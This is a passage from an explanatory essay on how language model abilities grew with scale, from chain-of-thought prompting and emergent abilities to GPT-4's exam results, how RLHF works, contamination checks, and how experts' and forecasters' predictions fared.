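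Another reason is that once a model has learned the easy patterns, such as grammar, it can improve only by learning the hard ones. Each hard pattern lowers the average loss very little, as with the culprit's name in Sutskever's detective novel. Getting "he" and "she" right in a sentence lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of who has died in a story lowers it by far less. Branwen estimated that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and that models were still more than 0.4 bits behind. To close that gap, models would have to learn things like cause and effect, logic and other people's intentions.

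The essay also cites image recognition and games, where larger networks had become more reliable too. GPT-3's improvement showed no sign of stopping, although Branwen had expected it to tail off by about 100 billion parameters. Cost was not yet a serious obstacle, because training GPT-3 took only about twice the estimated computation of AlphaGo Zero. A large company could afford a hundredfold or thousandfold increase.

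The trend could continue for a long time and still end before it reaches general intelligence, so none of this shows that the hypothesis is true. But Branwen's essay made predictions that people could check. Branwen expected models with trillions of parameters to be worth building, and benchmarks such as WinoGrande to be solved by about 10 trillion parameters. Branwen also asked whether people would soon be discussing a model 100 times as large, trained on text, images, video and robot data, as the backbone of an RL agent working on thousands of tasks, such as coding. In October 2025 Branwen answered that question by adding the note "Roughly, yes" to the essay.

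So even this enthusiastic defence of scaling included a role for RL. Branwen disagreed with DeepMind's researchers about the order, expecting prediction to provide most of the knowledge and RL then to put it to use. Branwen thought DeepMind had not built GPT-3 itself because it believed general intelligence would require inventing many separate algorithms. Five months after GPT-3's announcement, no other organisation had trained a comparable model of more than 17 billion parameters. By 2022, DeepMind had Gopher and Google had PaLM.

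The hypothesis was much vaguer about particular abilities. Branwen wrote that he didn't know what a model with a loss 30% below GPT-3's would be able to do.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

By 2022 it was clear that the first tests of a model could greatly underestimate its abilities. Google researchers led by Jason Wei found that models solved more problems if the examples in the prompt included the reasoning as well as the answer. For instance, a prompt might include the question of how many rolls a baker has left after filling four trays with six rolls each and selling nine. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 15, while a chain-of-thought example would first explain that 4 × 6 = 24 and 24 − 9 = 15. The model then writes out similar steps for a new question before answering it.

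When the examples in the prompt included written reasoning steps, PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose from 18% to 57%. PaLM's weights were the same in both tests, so the network must already have had much of the ability it needed. The written steps help because a Transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A problem with many steps may need more computation than the model can do if it answers immediately, but each step it writes becomes part of its input, so it can use the result in the next one.

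Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. A researcher who tried it on a model the size of GPT-2 would reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues listed chain-of-thought prompting among dozens of "emergent abilities", which they defined as abilities absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Other examples included three-digit arithmetic and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects such as history and law. Models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on MMLU, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

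If they were right, the surprise at GPT-3 and GPT-4 was unavoidable. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed this in 2023. In their view, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) sets out, the jumps come largely from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p⁵:

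| Accuracy per digit | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The model improves steadily, but its test score stays near zero and then rises suddenly. This effect probably explains part of the jump in GPT-3's addition scores. The jump also looks more abrupt than it might because OpenAI trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six of their tasks, they measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer and found that it improved even among small models that scored no better than chance. But they pointed out that strict scoring can't be the whole explanation, because some jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, which require only one choice per question.

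Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many stages of training on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Performance began to rise only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even on measures that give partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time during training, and noted that Schaeffer's group had accepted that some jumps might be real.

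A researcher in 2020 could therefore have foreseen some of the abilities that seemed surprising. Measuring how close small models came to the right sum, and not only how often they got it, might have shown that the models were learning to add. But the researcher would have had to know in advance which abilities to measure, and a loss threshold is little use for forecasting until some model has crossed it.

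Forecasting particular abilities is still difficult. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy on a task often follows a simple formula when researchers keep the training conditions the same, but is much harder to predict across models that different developers trained in different ways. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on some tasks falls as models get larger, or falls before it rises.

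## March 2023: what GPT-4 could do and what reinforcement learning had added

While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI used much smaller models to predict two of its results. One was its loss on a collection of the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computation used in training, a and b are fitted constants, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation a developer used. None of the models behind the curve had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, but the prediction was accurate.

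The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The researchers tracked the average logarithm of the share of attempts that passed, which shows improvement even when a model rarely succeeds. They left out the 15 hardest problems. Their forecasts for the rest were mostly good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

Other abilities were harder to forecast. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI also reported no forecast for the exams that made GPT-4 famous.

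### Exam results

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent past exams and commercial practice tests, without training it specifically for them. The table shows some of the scores, with approximate percentiles among human test takers in brackets. American law schools use the LSAT for admissions, and graduate schools use the GRE. AP exams follow advanced high-school courses and are graded from 1 to 5. The AMC 12 is a high-school mathematics competition, and Codeforces runs programming contests.

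| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without images | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (of 400) | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) | 298 (90th) |
| LSAT | 149 (40th) | 161 (83rd) | 163 (88th) |
| SAT Math (of 800) | 590 (70th) | 690 (89th) | 700 (89th) |
| GRE Quantitative (of 170) | 147 (25th) | 157 (62nd) | 163 (80th) |
| GRE Writing (of 6) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 | 4 | 4 |
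| AP English Literature | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 12 (of 150) | 30 | 48 | 60 |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 improved greatly on GPT-3.5 in law, calculus and chemistry, but did not improve on the writing and English literature exams. Its pattern of strengths and weaknesses was also very different from a person's. It scored at or above the 99th percentile on the semifinal of the US biology olympiad, but on AMC 10, a mathematics competition for younger students, it got 5 of 25 questions right, the score expected from guessing among five options.

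On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best system trained specifically for the test. OpenAI also used software to translate the questions into 26 other languages. In 24 of them, including Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than earlier models had in English. On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

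The middle column of the table suggests that GPT-4's ability to take in images as well as text was not responsible for the improvement. Without images, GPT-4 scored the same on the bar exam, ten points lower on SAT Math, and slightly higher on AMC 10 and a chemistry olympiad paper. Images helped most on GRE Quantitative, where they added 6 correct answers out of 40.

This comparison is an imperfect test of sight. In the multiple-choice sections, OpenAI replaced each picture with a tag containing a meaningless filename. In the free-response sections, it described the pictures in words and used the same answers for both columns, so these sections could not show any difference. The comparison also concerns pictures in the exam rather than in training, and OpenAI did not make clear whether the model without images had been trained on any. Still, GPT-4 kept most of its lead over GPT-3.5 when it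 had only text to work from.

### How RLHF works

After pretraining, OpenAI trained GPT-4 further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It published few details of this stage, but cited the method it had used a year earlier to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It has four steps:

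1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, such as a request for a short story about a bear at the beach. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which is still next-token prediction, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Models then wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked between 4 and 9 of them at a time. A ranking of 9 answers provides 36 comparisons between pairs.
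3. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number.
4. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored them, and an RL algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model has to turn rankings into scores. If a contractor preferred answer y_w to answer y_l for the prompt x, its loss on that pair is

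loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 3 and another a score of 1. The difference of 2 means that it expects a person to prefer the first answer 88% of the time. With natural logarithms, its loss is 0.13 if the contractor did prefer that answer and 2.13 if not.

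In the last step, training increases

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the language model currently gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that it gave the answer just after training on the demonstrations, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because RLHF had lowered the model's scores on several language tests.

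This is RL because the model produces its own answers and the rewards change its future behaviour. OpenAI had already used the algorithm, PPO, to train OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. But here the model has hardly any environment, with no game, browser or physical place to act in. The training program presents a prompt, accepts one answer, returns a reward and ends the episode. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because each action is rewarded immediately and does not affect which prompt comes next.

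RLHF also avoids the sparse rewards that caused OpenAI's browser agents to fail, because the reward model scores every answer and the model being trained can already write reasonable answers when RL begins. The reward model is a language model with a new final layer, so its ability to judge answers also depends on pretraining. For GPT-4, OpenAI added rewards from copies of GPT-4 that used written rules to check answers, for example to judge whether a refusal was appropriate.

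RLHF for InstructGPT took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large.

When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story requests, which is a sensible prediction if the page was a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT wrote a story in French about a frog, although more than 96% of its additional training data was in English. GPT-3 already had enough French to write the three requests, and the demonstrations and RLHF trained the model to carry out instructions.

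Training on people's preferences can also make answers worse. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

### The base model and the finished model

To test how much RLHF had added to GPT-4's abilities, OpenAI gave the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams and exam sections to both the base model and the RLHF model. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

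| Multiple-choice section | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Results on individual exams varied much more than the averages. The RLHF model did better than the base model on 13 exams and worse on 15, but many of the differences amount to only a few questions, such as 4 on GRE Quantitative and 3 on SAT Math. There is also no obvious pattern by subject, as the RLHF model scored higher in chemistry and lower in calculus.

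The GRE figures also show that this comparison did not use images. OpenAI calculated GRE scores by multiplying accuracy by 40 and adding 130. The RLHF model's 67.5% accuracy therefore gives a score of 157, which is GPT-4's score without images. With images, GPT-4 answered 82.5% of the questions correctly and scored 163.

This result is the strongest evidence in the GPT-4 report against the view that general problem solving requires RL. OpenAI also tested the base model on MMLU and HumanEval, where it scored 86.4% and 67.0% before any RLHF. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that RLHF lowers exam scores unless developers work to prevent it.

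But the test measured what the base model could do with a helpful prompt. OpenAI's researchers put several solved examples with explanations before each question, so that the natural way to continue the document was to explain and answer the new question. OpenAI acknowledged that the base model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions." The prompt therefore did part of what RLHF does for ordinary users.

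OpenAI also limited the comparison to multiple-choice questions because it thought its way of collecting free-response answers would favour the model trained to follow instructions. So the result is strong evidence against claim (b), that predicting text cannot produce general problem-solving ability, but like other exam results it is little evidence about claim (c), which concerns pursuing goals over many steps.

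RLHF did have some effects that these averages don't show. On TruthfulQA, which offers common misconceptions as wrong answers, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved a lot after RLHF. RLHF also made the model's confidence less accurate. When the base model gave an MMLU answer a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time, and this was less true after RLHF. This may be because next-token prediction rewards accurate probabilities, while RLHF rewards answers that people like.

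How well this supports the case for prediction also depends on the pretraining data, which OpenAI mostly kept secret. Gary Marcus complained in Communications of the ACM that without knowing the model's size, design or data, "we don't know what explains its success". OpenAI did disclose that it added problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. These were a tiny part of the total, but they show that OpenAI chose some of the training text deliberately rather than just taking whatever was on the web. The secrecy makes it hard to say which texts GPT-4 learned its skills from, but it matters less for comparing the model before and after RLHF, since both versions had the same pretraining.

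### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck got access to an early version of GPT-4 several months before its release. In a 155-page paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", they argued that the model was a step towards general intelligence. Bubeck described the work in a 2023 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*.

When Bubeck first gave GPT-4 mathematical puzzles and poems to analyse, he kept wondering whether the answers were somewhere on the internet. Answers to standard benchmarks might also have been in the training data. The designers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had put a secret code in their files to help detect whether a model had trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. OpenAI confirmed that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data by accident. Bubeck's group therefore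 made up unusual tasks and followed up on the model's answers.

In the best-known experiment, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents. The model had to write instructions for drawing shapes at particular coordinates. Its unicorn was crude, but it had a head, legs, a tail and a horn in suitable places. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, because few people would want one.

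He could not search the training data, so a follow-up experiment is more convincing. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald, the researchers deleted the code that drew the horn and asked the model to turn the picture back into a unicorn. The model added a horn, which required working out from the remaining code where the head was. Memorising a drawing would not have been enough unless the model also knew which shapes represented which parts.

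The puzzle of how to stack nine eggs with a book, a laptop and other objects also tested everyday physical knowledge. The model's answer was to spread the eggs out on the book and place the laptop on them, screen down, so that its flat, rigid surface would support the next layer. This arrangement used the book and laptop as shelves and spread the weight over the eggs, a use of these objects that few texts are likely to describe. The puzzle did not require anyone to test the arrangement with real eggs.

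Other tasks combined distant subjects. The model wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a letter in the voice of Mahatma Gandhi supporting an electron's campaign for US president. These are good evidence of breadth, because the training data is unlikely to have included these combinations, even if it included many proofs and letters.

### Planning failures

Bubeck and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was poor at tasks that require thinking ahead. In the podcast, Bubeck gave an example based on an equation:

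3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588

The model has to change one digit on the left side of 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 to produce a required total. To get 623, for example, it can change the 3 to an 8, because 8 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 56 + 567 = 623. A person would try several changes before choosing one, but GPT-4 tended to name a digit immediately and then try to justify it.

Bubeck connected this with the model writing one token at a time. If it first gives the wrong digit, the mistake "becomes part of its truth", in his words, and the most natural continuation may be an argument that the digit is right.

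*GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* describes a similar case, in which GPT-4 had to choose three numbers that form a prime when written side by side. It chose 2, 3 and 7 and declared 237 prime, although 237 is 3 × 79. To succeed, it would have had to consider the combined number before writing the first digit.

These failures don't show that next-token prediction cannot teach planning. A model that writes out several attempts first, as in chain-of-thought prompting, can do much of the search in its written output before answering. But GPT-4 often didn't do this without being prompted, and it rarely went back after a bad start. Bubeck also called discovering new mathematics a clear limit of 2023 systems, and wondered what it would mean if a future model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

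Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the "Sparks" paper an example of companies turning research papers into "PR pitches". He pointed out that its introduction describes its own approach as subjective and informal. Outside researchers could not repeat the experiments, because they used an early version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained against hate speech and other unwanted content. Microsoft said that the public version was less capable.

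The criticism is fair about the paper's title and its choice of examples. A striking success doesn't show how often the model would succeed on a hundred similar tasks. But the informal tests were useful, because the model might have seen any standard benchmark in training. The difference between the versions is also evidence about what RL contributed. If the later training made the model less capable, it probably didn't produce the abilities in the paper, though the early version may already have had some other training beyond prediction.

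### Contamination and the bar exam

A test score means less if the questions were in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI checked for it by removing spaces and punctuation from each question, picking three random stretches of 50 characters and searching the pretraining data for them. If any of the three turned up, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then calculated a new score without the contaminated questions.

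A check for test questions in GPT-4's training data found no matches for the bar exam. It flagged 39% of the LSAT questions, but GPT-4 did better on the others, getting 84% right compared with 64% of the flagged ones. It also flagged a quarter of the HumanEval problems, and removing them lowered the score only from 67.0% to 65.6%. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, GPT-4 did better on the flagged questions, getting 76% right compared with 60% of the rest, though only 10 of the 55 questions were unflagged.

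So exact copies of test questions explain little of GPT-4's performance. But the method would miss a reworded question, and OpenAI did not check the RLHF data. A model might also do well on familiar types of problem without having seen the exact question. GPT-4's programming results are consistent with this. On ten recent Codeforces contests, with ten attempts allowed per problem, its rating was below the 5th percentile, and it solved nothing in about half of the simulated contests. Contest problems are much harder than HumanEval's, though, so newness may not be the main reason for the low rating.

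A test of planning distinguished between the two explanations better. Researchers writing in Communications of the ACM renamed the actions and objects in planning problems without changing their logic. GPT-4's performance "plummeted precipitously", although the new names made no difference to ordinary planning software. GPT-4 must have relied heavily on familiar words. People would probably find the renamed problems harder too, but a large drop is a good reason not to treat success on the originals as evidence of a general ability to plan.

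The bar exam result had a different weakness. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, traced the claim that GPT-4 was in the top tenth to what appears to be a chart of scores from February sittings in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez obtained different percentiles for GPT-4's score by changing the comparison group:

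| Comparison group | All sections | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | about 69th |
| July test takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Those who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The figures for first-time candidates and for those who passed are estimates that use official averages and assume scores follow a bell curve. The researchers who ran the original bar exam test rejected the re-estimate, according to VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?*.

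Martínez repeated the multiple-choice section of the bar exam 50 times, and GPT-4 got 75.6% of the answers right, compared with 75.7% in the original study. The essay score is more doubtful. The original graders were lawyers, but they compared GPT-4's essays with examples of good answers and had neither the official marking guide nor the training that bar examiners receive. Still, GPT-4's total of 298 was 28 points above the usual pass mark, so Martínez thought the grading would have to be very wrong for it to have failed. GPT-3.5 scored around the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the improvement was still very large.

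### From exams to work

Passing the bar exam doesn't make GPT-4 a competent lawyer. As Martínez points out, the exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and legal work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Candidates also take the exam without books, while a model has learned from an enormous amount of text. GPT-4 was weaker on the essays, which are closer to legal work.

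Bubeck made a similar point about job interviews. GPT-4 easily passed mock interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon interview it beat every human user of the practice website. He thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers don't check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because people normally will, but GPT-4 didn't learn from its experience.

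METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. Many resembled real work, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering difficult questions with the help of the web. A program let the model run commands on a computer, see the results and choose its next action. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% with the same basic tools. This improvement was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

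The later training therefore mattered far more on these tasks than on exams. One likely reason is that a base model can easily slip out of its role when a task requires many actions, for example by inventing the computer's reply instead of waiting for it. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thought better ones would narrow the gap. It had also chosen tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between its agents. OpenAI's later training included imitation of demonstrations as well as RL, so the improvement can't all be credited to RL.

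The two comparisons are compatible. Pretraining had given GPT-4 knowledge and problem-solving skills in a wide range of subjects, and further training made it much better at using them in tasks that required a series of actions, though it was still unreliable at these. Even with better tools and a second model choosing among eight possible actions at each step, METR's best GPT-4 agent completed only 38% of tasks METR considered moderately easy.

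## 2022–2025: how wrong the forecasts were and who changed their minds

A new AI system can surprise people because it came early or because it came from a method they thought would fail. A researcher who predicted in 2015 that a program trained on huge amounts of text would pass the bar exam in 2040 would have been wrong about speed, while one who predicted that an agent raised in simulated worlds would pass it in 2023 would have been wrong about method. Only errors about method bear on whether reinforcement learning (RL) and interaction were necessary, but most of the forecasts written before GPT-4 concern speed. The best evidence about method is a 2022 survey of language researchers.

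### What language researchers believed in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers in May and June 2022, about nine months before GPT-4's release. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe* reports whether respondents agreed with a list of controversial statements and how many of their peers they guessed would agree. The results cover 327 people who had each co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

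The respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. 51% agreed, and respondents' average guess of that figure was 49%, so they knew that the question divided them. Agreement rose to 67% for a model that could also learn from sources such as images, sensors and motors. The 16-point difference is a rough estimate of the share of researchers who thought grounding would make understanding possible. Among respondents in the United States, 61% thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe.

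They were much more sceptical about scale. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with the data and computing power that might exist this century, could solve practically any important problem in NLP. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of a sentence's syntax, and 51% thought some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. Over 72% thought the field focused too much on scaling up.

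Respondents also overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling. On average, they guessed that 47% would agree with the statement about it, which was the largest error in the survey. The belief was evidently much less common than its visibility suggested. Anyone who remembers half the field in 2022 expecting scaling to solve everything may be remembering the conversation on Twitter, where 37% of the respondents had heard about the survey.

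GPT-4 did not prove the other 83% wrong, because the statement about scaling is so strong that a researcher could reject it and still expect a model that passes exams. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined, so two respondents could expect the same behaviour from a model and still give different answers. 57% agreed that recent work was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that statement gave both language modelling and RL as examples, so the survey does not separate opinions of the two. The survey does show that, two years after GPT-3, most specialists doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough, and many expected to need ideas from linguistics that GPT-4's builders never reported using.

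### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would achieve on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. The tests were MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and two vision tests. The table shows the results after the first year.

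| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters didn't expect any model to pass 50% until 2025. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters were 90% sure would contain them. Google announced the MATH score on the last day of the forecast period, so the forecasts would have looked far better if Google had waited until July. The forecasters were slightly too optimistic about the altered images.

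Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, set the MATH record. So the contest's largest forecasting error was about a system that had learned by predicting text. The forecasters predicted only scores, so we can't tell whether they doubted the method or just expected it to take longer.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts, with his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the results for June 2023. GPT-4 had set the record on MMLU with 86.4%. The median forecast on Hypermind in July 2022 had been 72.5%, and GPT-4's score was far outside the range that its forecasters thought likely. Steinhardt had given about a one-in-three chance to a score of at least 86.4%, and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. So by mid-2022, people who had followed the previous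 year's results closely could forecast GPT-4's exam performance reasonably well.

His reasons came closer than anything else in the contest to predicting which methods would bring progress. He expected gains on MMLU to come from general improvements to language models, especially scaling them up, and gave only a 20% chance that systems that look up documents would contribute. He was largely right, since GPT-4 got its score with five worked examples in the prompt and without looking up documents.

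On MATH, the best score by June 2023 was 69.6%, from a further-trained version of GPT-4. Steinhardt guessed that 11 points of the improvement came from a larger model with better-planned training and more data. He attributed another 8 to OpenAI having the model write solutions and then training it on the ones with correct final answers. He thought that having less mathematical text than Minerva had lowered the score by about a point. Training a model on its own successful attempts is close to RL, although the model learns from those solutions by ordinary prediction. If Steinhardt's guesses are about right, learning from success was already improving the model's mathematics in early 2023, but by less than pretraining was.

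The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was larger, and its forecasts covered a longer period. From June to October 2022, it collected forecasts from 169 people, including experts on the subjects in question and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The answers to 38 of the questions were known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The next table uses figures from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities that participants had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages.

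| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were especially low. They gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%, and Minerva had nearly reached that level by the time many of them submitted their answers. General caution about technology doesn't explain this, because both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about clean energy, and expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

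These forecasts were also about how fast AI would progress. The olympiad result is particularly weak evidence about next-token prediction, because by 2025 developers were using a lot of RL on top of pretraining. A participant who gave gold a low probability in 2022 might have been right that next-token prediction alone would not reach that level so soon.

Steinhardt noticed that the experts in the tournament had done better than he would have guessed from hallway conversations with colleagues. He thought this was partly because experts who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right, and partly because people think harder when they have to write down a number. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that everyone was surprised, which usually rely on informal remarks.

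### Longer-term forecasts and an economist's bet

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Similar surveys had given 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so nearly all of the shift came in the year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, when the date moved thirteen years earlier.

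The dates depend heavily on the question's wording. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance in particular years implied 34. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations, which should mean nearly the same as automating all tasks, the date was 2116. But even 34 years was shorter than the combined figure of 37 from 2022, so the change in opinion seems real.

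Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. The changes were small partly because researchers already expected AI to do most of these tasks within a decade. They still thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

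Grace and colleagues did not ask respondents whether advanced AI would come from training on text or from agents that learn through interaction. The closest they came was asking how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of a given input. Respondents thought all the inputs were important, with the falling cost of computation mattering most and new algorithms and researchers' effort least.

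Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, left an unusually clear record of being wrong. He gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, he reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and he saw no good reason to make an exception for AI. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that by the end of January 2029 no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his recent exams. A reader replied that anyone who follows this base rate will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that changes the world.

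Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm. It scored 73 out of 100, which would have ranked fourth in the class. An A started at 60. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he concluded. He did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

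GPT-4 got full marks on both questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued. It got 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing car mechanics, where it failed to work out that restricting supply raises wages if demand doesn't fall. But it got 17 out of 20 for explaining how inflation erodes the minimum wage, which requires some of the same reasoning about supply and demand, so the marks don't clearly show that it had mainly learned what economists say.

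Caplan first thought that his earlier blog post containing the exam had got into the training data. Friends assured him that it had not, and in his *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, the model scored 74 out of 90 on an exam for a different course. Barnett had also graded the original exam himself in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. He tried to be as strict as Caplan but was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet.

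Caplan misjudged how fast AI would improve, not how it would learn, since his argument applied to any new technology. Barnett made a similar mistake. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

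### Hinton, Hassabis and Sutton

Individual researchers' accounts of their own surprise are less systematic, but they can show which belief changed. The best-known example is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Asked whether machines would become more intelligent than people, he said, "I have suddenly switched my views", in an interview quoted by Hamilton (2023) in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*. Sara Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain.

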